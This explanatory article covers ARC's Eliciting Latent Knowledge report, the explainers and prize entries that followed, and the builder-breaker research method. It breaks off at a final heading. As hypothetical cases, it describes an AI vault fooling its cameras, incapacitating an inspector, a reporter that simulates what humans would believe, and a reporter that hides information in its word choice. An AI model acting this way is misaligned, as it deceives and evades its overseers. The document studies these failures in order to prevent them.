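# Explainers and summaries of ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge report, and the assumptions they made visible

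## The problem the 2021 report set

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine learning model to report what it knows about the world, including when humans cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and set out the version that later writers took up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep future machine learning systems in line with human interests, published the report in December 2021. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote it for ARC with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

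Knowledge is "latent" in this sense when a model learns it because it helps with the training task but does not output it. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the example of a video model that works out the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame, but outputs only pictures.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* was meant to describe the problem, suggest approaches to it, and show by example how ARC does research. The report says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were interested in the problem's central difficulty long before ARC was. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes that difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It says the report's main contribution is a range of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard and important.

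ARC has since moved on from most of those approaches, as it wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the current work, which is to estimate from a network's internal structure how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting to observe such behaviour in samples. ARC's home page still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda and method.

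### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a large number of sensors and actuators, which are devices that move or switch things. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate all the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so the owner has an AI control them.

The AI chooses its actions by search. Its central component is the predictor, a learned model that uses the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries it out. People watch predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then looks for action sequences whose predicted footage they would judge good. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow. Many are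 far too complicated, but people don't need to follow them because they judge only the predicted result.

The design can also go wrong here. Suppose one plan stops the thief, and the camera keeps showing the diamond on its pedestal. Under another plan, the thief takes the diamond, but a convincing fake or a tampered camera produces the same footage. The people see identical predictions, so they give both plans the same score. Nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond safe, and the search may well find the other plan first if faking the footage is easier.

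ARC thinks it is sensible to add sensors, such as cameras that watch one another, and to have more attentive people monitor them, but does not want to rely on this. A sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat any given set of sensors, and if the sensors did hold, that would depend on lucky circumstances. ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case. It also dislikes that the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. The same argument applies to sending a person into the vault to look, because ARC treats a human inspector as one more sensor. It imagines the SmartVault, probably working with other AI systems, incapacitating the inspector and writing the inspection report itself.

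One could also decline to build machines that pick incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" warns that such machines may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to deploy them anyway. Neither reply shows that extra cameras would fail on any system likely to exist soon, so someone content with protection that works for the next few years could accept all of this and still buy the cameras.

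### Asking the predictor

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead proposes getting the missing information from the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after an elaborate theft, it must somehow have taken account of the moment when the camera stops showing the real room. So information about the tampering seems to be somewhere in its calculations, even though the footage doesn't show it.

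*ARC's first technical report* limits the problem to clear questions that humans already understand, a restriction it calls narrow elicitation. One example is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The question is about the room rather than the AI's intentions, and people understand what it means for a camera to show, or not to show, what is in front of it. A person who gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without learning how the trick worked. Cotra wrote in a reply under the report's forum copy that humans need not be able to understand how the diamond was stolen, as long as they can understand that it is gone.

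To make such questions possible, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds a part to the model, called the reporter. The report treats the predictor as working in two stages, first figuring out what is going on and then turning the result into video. The reporter reads the internal state that the first stage produces, takes a question in human language and returns an answer. The task is to train the reporter so that its answers match what the predictor has worked out.

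### Bayes nets

Whether a training method will produce such a reporter depends on what the predictor looks like inside, and nobody can say that in advance for a model that does not exist yet. The authors therefore choose a simple test case, in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second node's values depend on the value of the first. Together these local dependencies fix a probability for every complete state of affairs:

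P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it. Inference means calculating how likely the various values of all the other nodes are once some values are known. Running the net forwards to generate a random scenario is easy, but inference can be very hard because it means finding the best explanations for the observations.

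The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the action sequence, infers probabilities for all the other nodes, and reads off the second part of the video. The nodes in between may represent something as large as whether the diamond is in the room or as small as the voltage on a wire. If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of the probabilities it inferred must reflect the tampering.

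*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also models the people who supply the training answers as reasoning with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer what probably happened, and use the relevant nodes to answer each question.

Christiano and colleagues concede that any real model will be messier than this. They argue that a predictor of this kind is still possible, so a training method should work on it. They also expect that if the messiness made any difference, it would make honest reporting harder.

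The report uses the diamond's location to illustrate translation between the two nets. The human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. To fill in the human node, one goes through the positions until the diamond turns up, then sets the node to the option that covers those coordinates. ARC hopes for a function of this kind for every node in the human net, but admits in a note that it cannot say precisely what the functions should do in general, or even why they should exist.

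### Two reporters

A reporter that uses such functions is the direct translator, the kind of reporter "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims to produce. It maps the predictor's picture of events into the human net, then answers the question from the relevant human nodes, as a person would.

The unwanted reporter, the human simulator, takes much less from the predictor: only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, which is what a person would see. It then runs the human's own inference on these and reports the conclusion. Write z for everything the predictor has inferred and v for what a person would see. Let T be the translation into human nodes, H the human's inference, and A the final step from human nodes to an answer. The two reporters then compute:

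- direct translator: A(T(z))
- human simulator: A(H(v))

The last step is the same in both. Their answers agree whenever a person looking at v would reach the conclusion that z supports, so they can differ only where that person would be mistaken. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models to behave well under stronger oversight than they had in training, still uses both names in this sense.

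### The baseline and its counterexample

The first training method in the report is the one most people would try. The developers train the reporter only on simple situations, because people can answer questions about those reliably but would often get the hard cases wrong. To produce simple situations, they let a weak AI run the SmartVault, so that a person can follow its plans from the video and the list of actions. This AI may sometimes try to tamper with the sensors, but only in extremely obvious ways. The developers train the reporter on people's answers about these episodes and hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

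The hope has some basis, because the predictor already needs to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* made the same argument earlier in 2021. It also gave the counterargument that predicting what a human would answer is natural to learn too, especially for an AI whose task already involves predicting humans.

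Four cases are enough to show the trouble. The question each time is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the person sees | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Thief leaves, pedestal empty | No | No | No | Yes |
| Theft with obvious tampering | Thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens | No | No | No | Yes |
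| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond on the pedestal | No | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the ones people gave. Both reporters answer correctly on the first three rows, so their losses there are equal. They differ only on the fourth row, and the developers have no reliable way to put that row into the data, because a person labelling the episode would write "yes". Which reporter training produces then depends on something other than the answers, such as which is simpler or takes less calculation. Eliciting Latent Knowledge claims only that training might produce the human simulator, which is enough to reject the method by the report's rules. If it did, the search would again reward plans that fool the camera.

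*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. This condition makes the result narrower than the title suggests. The proof shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not cover methods that look inside the model and prefer one kind of reporter to another. It also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when no translation between concepts is needed.

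Labellers' mistakes break the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator in the simulator's favour. Suppose the training data includes an undetectable theft that a person labels "yes". The human simulator reproduces the mistake and incurs no penalty, while the direct translator outputs "no" and is penalised. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally will be the simulator.

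The 2021 report mostly sets such errors aside. An appendix suggests ways to reduce them, such as penalising only answers that a person can confidently call worse than an alternative, or training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it needs 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 is enough, but getting a billion examples without a mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion. The report argues that it makes sense to start with the case of perfect labels, because the baseline can fail even then, and that a method which favoured the direct translator on perfect data would still work with at least a few mistakes. It differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky over which part of the problem to attack first, noting that he had earlier discussed essentially the same counterexample but seemed more concerned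 about data quality.

### The plan of the report

The report then becomes a game in which a "builder" proposes training methods and a "breaker" looks for cases that defeat them. In the first group of proposals, the builder tries to enrich the data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the results; AI assistants could improve human understanding; or people could adopt the best Bayes net that a computer can find. Better-informed versions of the human simulator defeat the first two. The third fails if the best net has no node for anything like a diamond. The report therefore turns to ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of the predictor's model correspond to human concepts.

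The second group leaves the data unchanged and adds a regularizer, a penalty meant to choose between reporters that fit the data equally well. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalizing complexity, computation time, reliance on the last stages of the predictor's calculation, reporters that would work with many different predictors, and inconsistent answers across different inputs. It gives a counterexample to each penalty, but describes the arguments against the computation time and consistency penalties as far from conclusive.

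The main text of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" ends by arguing for seeking a solution that works however training shapes the model. It suggests that such a solution could supply much of what is needed to build a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

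## The explainers, summaries and prize entries that followed

Between January and September 2022, at least nine writers published explanations of the ELK report or work close to it. Most appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that carry much of the informal research on making AI systems do what people intend. In the same months, ARC ran a contest for new answers to the problem, and a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran one for clear explanations of AI safety research in general.

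### What counts as a distillation

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, two founders of the online machine learning journal *Distill*, gave the word "distillation" its current sense in their 2017 essay "Research Debt". Research debt is the difficulty that builds up in a field when researchers explain ideas poorly, leave them half digested or settle on bad notation. Distillation is the work of reducing that debt by making a complex subject easier to understand, and a distillation is a text that re-explains existing research more briefly or clearly.

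One forum commenter disliked the word "distillation" because a few sentences are often enough to state an idea but leave steps that are too large for the reader, so the idea needs diluting instead. *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?*, a short forum post, distinguishes contractive distillations, which shorten the original, from expansive ones, which explain it in more detail.

Explainers are easy to confuse with several related forms. A summary shortens the original but keeps its order and terms. An introduction is for newcomers and may leave most of the original out. A reframing puts the problem in different terms, which can change the problem itself. A critique argues that the research is mistaken or not worth doing. One example is Miss Aligned AI's *ELK shaving* (2022), a one-minute read whose pseudonymous author asks how trusting a reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI. A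 prize entry proposes a new training strategy, so it adds to the research. One text can combine two of these forms. Turner's *ELK Proposal* (2022), a strategy posted on LessWrong, opens with a summary of the problem and invites readers who know it to skip ahead.

Marius Hobbhahn's June 2022 post has both "distillation" and "summary" in its title. The student contest inspired it, but Hobbhahn wrote that it had turned out to be more of a summary. He thought the main idea of ELK took less than two minutes to explain, so the value lay in the separate approaches and how they interact. He also thought a 50-page report put people off, and that they could get most of it from a text less than a fifth as long. The post follows the report's order and naming and copies its figures.

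By the definition above it is still a distillation, because it is much briefer, but only some of its passages are also clearer. Hobbhahn added his own comparison of the human simulator to a political leader's advisers who have learned to say what the leader wants to hear. But one reader had to go to an older post to understand his account of imitative generalization, the technique behind the proposal that people adopt the best model a computer can find. Hobbhahn had already marked that passage as one he might have misunderstood.

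### Whether condensing exposes assumptions

Anyone shortening an argument has to check whether the conclusion still follows without each passage they want to cut. If it doesn't, the passage contained a premise, and the writer has to state that premise in fewer words.

Hobbhahn left out the Bayes nets, noting that readers did not strictly need them. The basic worry about the human simulator can be explained without them, using the four SmartVault cases. The objection to penalising complexity is harder to explain this way. It needs a case in which translating the AI's model into human terms is more complicated than simulating a person, and the report uses the nets to describe such a case precisely. A writer who tries to explain both arguments without the nets will see that the objection assumes a good deal about how the predictor thinks, while the basic worry assumes very little.

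Some readers expect a distillation to make assumptions visible. One of them, commenting on a post by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, asked that a distillation do at least some work to "clarify any assumptions" in the original. That request is not evidence that shortening a text tends to clarify its assumptions.

Karnofsky drew out an assumption in the ELK report by reviewing a draft rather than summarizing it. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), he recalled asking why a few very basic steps would not solve the problem. The draft mentioned the steps but did not explain why they fail, because Christiano and his co-authors had assumed readers would see why. They then changed the text. Karnofsky found it easier to ask good naive questions when he was trying to solve the problem himself.

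Shortening an argument can also hide a premise. A summarizer who shares the premise with the original author may not recognize it as one and may cut the passage that contains it, which makes the argument read more smoothly. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) compares distillation to a macro in programming, a short name that stands in for a longer piece of code. People use macros so that they don't have to read the code, and people who use a summary the same way won't see what the original argument assumes.

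In "Call For Distillers" (April 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that many of his colleagues write up their results badly, and that even good writers lose time over it. One of his own posts came out about two months after he had the rough mathematics. He wanted people who could work out what a piece of mathematics means intuitively and why it is interesting. Some would choose published work to explain, and others would work alongside a researcher, for which his example was Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report.

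A critical post soon followed. Its author thought that almost nobody can reliably produce good explanations, so encouragement and prize money would mostly yield mediocre ones, and argued for studying exposition as a science. Wentworth endorsed the criticism and agreed that his call had missed the main bottleneck. He added that good explainers should be unusually easy to identify. He thought the main risk was that people would think they understood when they didn't, which they can largely avoid by using their new understanding for something. With ELK, they could try to propose a strategy or break one.

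Another commenter complained that most distillations on the forum, including many of his own, had been useful exercises for their writers but useless to most other people. If so, writers may have noticed assumptions while summarizing that they didn't mention in the published text.

### ARC's prize, January to March 2022

ARC opened its contest on 3 January 2022, less than three weeks after the report came out. Entrants could win without solving ELK. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that could handle every counterexample published so far. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy ARC had not considered that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break.

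ARC gave entrants a list of nine features of the hard cases, which the report introduces one by one over many pages. One is that the predictor's Bayes net can be arbitrarily more complicated than the human's. Another is that a model may be able to predict a person's mistaken belief before it has worked out the truth. Entrants had to submit a proposal that succeeded when all nine held at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

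Here condensing did make premises visible, and ARC had a practical reason to do it, since nobody can play the game without knowing which moves the breaker may make. But the list relies heavily on links to the report, so someone who read only the list would learn what ARC assumes but often not why ARC thinks such cases are possible.

Two days later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published his invitation to enter the contest, addressed to people interested in AI risk generally, including those who would never work at ARC. The contest was mostly meant to find possible recruits for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu, but Karnofsky thought others would judge the field better if they tried some of the work. He warned that most entrants would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, because the report was extremely dense and nobody had tested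 it for clarity. His detailed account of the problem is in an appendix made up mostly of excerpts from the report.

On 11 January Adam Scherlis posted a more technical explainer, *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (Scherlis 2022). It covers two posts that Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had written the summer before. The posts address a problem close to ELK: how to get something like the direct translator when something like the human simulator is simpler. Christiano thought that understanding their algorithm would help people working on ELK. Scherlis had found it confusing and wrote the explainer for others who were also confused.

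He began by taking the machine learning out. Suppose a process draws pairs (a, b) at random with probability p(a, b). The wanted pair (a₊, b₊) is less likely than an unwanted pair (a₋, b₋), and no available test tells them apart. Both pairs also meet a condition G. If one keeps a₋ and draws b again, G will usually still hold, but if one keeps a₊, it will usually fail. The procedure draws a once, then keeps redrawing b until G holds. A pair that meets G now comes up with probability

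p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

where p(G | a) is the chance that G holds for that a and a random b. To take invented numbers, let the wanted pair have probability 0.001 and the unwanted pair 0.01, and let G hold 2% of the time for a₊ and 80% of the time for a₋. The new probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0125, so the wanted pair has gone from a tenth as likely as the other to four times as likely.

Scherlis then returned to machine learning, where b is roughly the model's picture of the world and a is the machinery that turns this picture into answers. Here he had to state the simple version's assumptions. It uses repeated random drawing in place of gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network step by step, and he conceded that the substitution is not fully rigorous. He also assumed that people had answered the training questions correctly. He admitted to being confused about how to divide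 a real model into a and b, and he warned that the procedure might favor some other unwanted pair even more. He found these assumptions by rebuilding the argument from a simpler case, which expanded it rather than condensing it.

ARC announced the first winners on 26 January in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which reported 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. Karnofsky also entered and would have received $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

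The contest closed on 15 February, and ARC published *ELK prize results* on 9 March. It had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. ARC cautioned that its standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest, and that not winning a prize was weak evidence of a proposal's value.

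Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much they would converge. The entrants had read the same report, with the same example strategies and the same division of the model into predictor and reporter, so their agreement is weak evidence that the report describes the problem correctly. They may also have converged because these are the natural ideas to have about the problem.

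ARC did not publish most of the proposals. It described the main families, which covered about 90% of them, and encouraged entrants to post their own. A few did, and their forum posts are most of what survives in the entrants' own words. For most of the other entries, the public record is the judges' summary, which is arranged by the counterexample that defeats each family. A summary arranged this way records the assumptions that ARC attacked, but is less likely to record one that ARC and an entrant shared.

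### The student contest and the later explainers

Wentworth's call inspired the student contest, which ran in the spring of 2022. The Berkeley group counted 48 entries from 26 universities after removing duplicates and earlier drafts. Entrants could choose any suitable piece of research, and the top two entries were about subjects other than ELK. Adam Khoja came first with an explanation of Wentworth's work on selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agent that selection pressures tend to produce. Gabriel Wu came second with an explanation of adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it.

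Two judges, drawn from a panel of five people who worked on alignment, scored each entry. They rated depth of understanding, clarity, concision, accessibility and originality of insight, gave an overall rating, and could add points for merits the other criteria missed. No criterion covered whether an entry stated the assumptions of the original, though an entrant who found a hidden premise could still have earned credit for depth or originality.

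Two of the ELK explainers began as contest entries. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* (Variengien, 2022) tells the problem as a story for readers with no background in machine learning. King Croesus keeps his gold in a cave and trains the three-headed dog Cerberus to guard it from magpies. One head, Delphy, draws a map of how the cave will look from above after a given action. Another, Hasky, answers the king's questions, and the third, Ely, learns to predict whether Croesus would be pleased.

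After a long sequence of piston movements, a magpie disappears from Delphy's map, and Hasky reports that it is outside. If Hasky is a direct translator, the bird has gone. But a human simulator would only give the guess Croesus would have made, and the bird may be under the gold, where a map drawn from above cannot show it. Croesus also plays the builder, and his friend Lydia plays the breaker. Alexandre Variengien pictures a training scheme as a jar of balls, one for each Hasky it might produce, and Lydia wins if even one ball is red. A glossary at the end matches the characters to terms in the report.

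Fabien Roger wrote the other entry, "How To Know What the AI Knows", in May and posted it in September. He replaced the vault and the diamond with an AI that writes a paper containing a recipe for a cancer drug. Experts cannot tell what the recipe would do. He describes the AI as a factory that turns requests into ideas through a chain of intermediate ideas, most of them unlabelled. Training the AI to answer questions could go wrong in two ways. It might build a separate answering system that doesn't use the factory's ideas, or it might send the questions to a part it already uses to predict people.

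Rubi Hudson's post of 19 July distills the thoughts and proposal in "ELK Thought Dump", a set of notes responding to the report that Abram Demski published in February. Demski is an alignment researcher whose contest entry won a prize. LessWrong estimates a reading time of 17 minutes for his notes and 16 for the distillation, so any improvement must be mainly in clarity.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) probably reached the widest general readership of these texts. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog, began with language models. Asked what happens when you break a mirror, a weak model answers that the mirror is broken, while a stronger one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because that is how such sentences usually continue. He then explained the SmartVault and three of the report's strategies, chosen as a representative sample,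 with page numbers for readers who wanted the original. He also quoted a critic, which few explainers of the report did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected a reporter to fail just when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrew its training.

Two short posts followed in September. Luk27182 (2022) wrote *A bite-sized introduction to ELK* as an undergraduate finishing a course on machine learning safety. He suggested that the report's length, which he put at a hundred pages, kept people from working on the problem. (Hobbhahn's figure of 50 pages probably leaves out the appendices.) The post is a guided exercise in which readers see a strategy and a counterexample, then try to repair the strategy before reading an answer. This is close to Wentworth's remedy for the illusion of understanding, although readers can check their repairs only against the post's own answers.

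Two days later, sudo (2022) published *The ELK Framing I've Used* for people who already knew the report. In this framing, an optimizer acts on the world, a predictor forecasts the effects, and a describer gives feedback on the resulting state. Sudo acknowledged that this was a slightly different problem but thought it kept the core difficulty.

| Published | Text | Intended reader | Length | Form |
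|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2022 | Karnofsky | People interested in AI risk | About 4,000 words | Invitation with abridgement |
| 11 January | Scherlis | Readers confused by the algorithm | 10 minutes | Expansive distillation |
| 27 May | Variengien | Non-technical readers | 16 minutes | Introduction as fiction |
| 8 June | Hobbhahn | People put off by the report's length | 21 minutes | Summary |
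| 19 July | Hudson | Readers following the ELK debate | 16 minutes | Distillation of a response |
| 25 July | Astral Codex Ten | General readers | About 4,500 words | Introduction with criticism |
| 4 September | Roger | Newcomers to the problem | 5 minutes | Introduction by analogy |
| 17 September | Luk27182 | Beginners with some machine learning | 6 minutes | Introduction with exercises |
| 19 September | sudo | People who know the report | 1 minute | Reframing |

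The reading times are LessWrong's own estimates. Even shorter versions appeared later. Qin (2023), in *A personal explanation of ELK concept and task*, reduced the problem to a few lines and identified it with "faithful model distillation", a term from machine learning for training one model to reproduce another's behaviour. Qin describes the reporter as a surrogate for the original model on a given task, and leaves out the vault and the person watching the camera.

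## The builder and breaker game as a research method

Paul Christiano was working this way before the ELK report named the builder and breaker roles, and he played both himself. In *My research methodology* (2021), he described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails.

Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

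1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data think.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the case doesn't hold together. This can mean asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it, or showing that training would produce the wanted reporter after all.

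If the builder wins the argument, the breaker goes back to step 2 and looks for another case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, but can often revise the desired reporter first, using ideas from the bad one.

The game can end with a strategy that appears to work on paper and is ready to test in practice, or with a test case that defeats every strategy the players can think of and makes them doubt that ELK is possible. Christiano counts a general story about why alignment might be impossible as a second kind of victory, because it would show where the difficulty lies. Both endings depend on somebody running out of ideas, so the result is only as good as the players' persistence and imagination.

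### What the players have to accept

The breaker has to describe a possible case but doesn't have to show that it is likely. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the builder loses the round if their strategy fails on a Bayes-net predictor, however unlikely such a predictor is. A builder who calls a case "implausible" in step 5 must mean that it contradicts itself or something we know about the world, not just that it is unrealistic.

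One reader of the report's forum copy thought Bayes nets were part of the method. Cotra explained that they were just the case the breaker had picked. A builder who can handle that case wins the round, and the breaker can then propose a more complicated one. ARC also tries other simple cases, such as a predictor that makes deductions from a set of premises.

The burden of proof falls on the builder. In a comment on *My research methodology*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides a failure story is convincing enough to send him back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he called a pretty low bar.

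One of the 2021 report's counterexamples assumes that gradient descent can discover things about the world that people doing science could not discover with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues agree that a builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can. But they don't see how a builder could show this if the breaker answers "no" each time the builder suggests a way people might learn the fact in question.

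Christiano once caught a contradiction in one of his own stories. It concerned imitative generalization, which searches for the model of the world that best helps people make predictions. In the story, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data directly off the simulated computer that stores them. To let people make the same predictions, a model must contain the same low-level facts. Adding facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds would make the model less probable to begin with and wouldn't improve its predictions, so the search wouldn't select a model that includes them. Christiano then noticed that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself.

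That would have been a win for the builder, but Christiano brought the difficulty back by changing the story. In the new version, the AI reasons about some things more coarsely, while still using a model that is lower-level than ours or just alien to us. The contradiction had been in a detail that the breaker could replace, so finding it didn't help the strategy.

The breaker has limits too, so in practice the "worst case" is the worst one the players haven't agreed to rule out. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case they say "banana". Such a reporter is possible, but they think realistic regularization would deal with it. The wrong answer also has to be clearly wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, a reporter that still places the diamond in the room has failed. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon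 atoms one by one over many years, the right answer is less obvious, so the case doesn't count. Christiano also sometimes adds an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, then throws out any story that violates it.

Both players can be vague as long as they could be precise if asked. A builder usually starts with a broad idea, such as labelling only the cases people feel sure about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy of that kind at once. If this is hard, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare the players to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalize it. If nobody could make a vague counterexample precise, that would suggest the players had trusted their intuitions too much.

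Eliciting Latent Knowledge makes one counterexample unusually precise in an appendix, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Short pieces of code define the predictor, the human's reasoning and both reporters. Most of the report's other counterexamples are never defined this precisely, so readers have to trust that they could be.

Since ELK has no formal definition, human judgment settles disputes about whether a model "really knew" the right answer. Christiano and colleagues call this unsatisfying but say it has made little difference so far, because existing strategies fail in ways nobody would argue about.

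Deciding when to give up on a strategy also takes judgment, and the players may be less strict about this than the rules suggest. Shah pointed out that people had raised a serious objection years earlier to iterated amplification, a scheme in which AI assistants help a person with parts of a task too hard to do alone. The objection was that it might not work for translating between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah asked what had changed to make this a reason to look for a different algorithm. Christiano said there had probably never been a time when he couldn't tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he had still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. He also saw no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and starting a new one.

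### Proof, experiment and red-teaming

In this game, as in mathematics, a single counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. But a win for the builder is much weaker than a proof, because it means only that nobody has found a case where the strategy fails. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. At best, he hopes for some convincing arguments, along with years of trying and failing to find a plausible failure story.

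Theoretical computer scientists also design algorithms for the worst case, which might be a graph (a set of points joined by links) on which an algorithm runs slowly. They can write down every point and link, but nobody can describe a possible future in that much detail. Christiano accepts that this gives theorists a firmer sense of what counts as a hard case. He finds a closer parallel in the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into formal definitions of security.

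Friedl and colleagues have tried to take that later step for ELK. They use causal influence diagrams, which can describe how an agent's training environment relates to the agent's picture of it. With these diagrams, they define honesty and separate latent variables from ones people can observe, which lets them prove results for any agent that meets stated conditions. One encouraging result is that, in some circumstances, developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by giving it correct feedback in training. But they give the agent and the developers the same variables, so their proofs leave out the mismatch of concepts behind ARC's main counterexamples. The game can deal with that mismatch because its players don't need to define it first.

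The players of this game reason about what training could do to a model that nobody has built, while an experiment shows what training did to a particular model. Christiano puts experiments later. If he had a precise algorithm and still couldn't tell a failure story about it, he would implement it next. He also expects to need experiments for questions that argument can't settle, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as an ordinary one. He thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered, and he never proposed that the field wait for theory.

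The breaker's job sounds most like red-teaming, in which people attack a working system to find its weaknesses. But a red team has to make the system fail, while the breaker only has to describe a possible failure and also gets to decide what the system looks like inside. A successful breaker has therefore found a gap in the argument for a strategy rather than a flaw in a real system.

### The prize rules

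In the contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022, an entry won if the breaker had to specify something new about the test case to make the strategy fail. ARC's list of nine features therefore recorded the assumptions the breaker had already made, and it could grow during the contest. When several people submitted a similar idea, ARC could post it in the comments with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle, so a strategy that qualified in the first week of January might no longer qualify in February. ARC had already added counterexamples in response to four earlier proposals that received retroactive prizes.

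The other conventions also became instructions to entrants. Entrants could argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent, which is step 5 of the game. They could stay vague if they supplied a new counterexample that defeated their whole category of strategies; otherwise, they had to be precise enough for ARC to see how to implement the idea. ARC advised anyone proposing a regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case with all nine features where the regularizer favored the direct translator. It also warned entrants that the breaker's favorite move is to suppose that the model has learned to do exactly what the loss rewards.

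Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that the rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion. Afterward, it wrote that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls. One difficulty was deciding when a counterexample counts as new. For example, several entrants proposed penalizing a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes. The 2021 report had discussed a similar penalty for relying on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. That penalty fails when the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true, while the entrants' penalty fails when computing what a person will believe takes fewer activations than computing what is true.

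ARC described these as "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and was unsure whether such entries deserved a prize. It mostly did not have to decide, because most entries had other elements that required a more complex counterexample to defeat.

In another case, ARC judged entries by how much more the breaker had to assume to defeat them. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers help a second AI with a task. A bad reporter could pass this test by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought such a channel would essentially always be available, so the breaker wasn't assuming anything substantial, and entries that failed this way received only honorable mentions. Entries that blocked the channel won prizes, because the breaker then had to assume that a reporter could easily hide information in the facts it made up.

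ARC wrote the contest's list of counterexamples, played the breaker and judged the results itself, so an entrant who thought a counterexample was incoherent could only try to persuade the people who had proposed it.

### Sam Marks's continuity proposal

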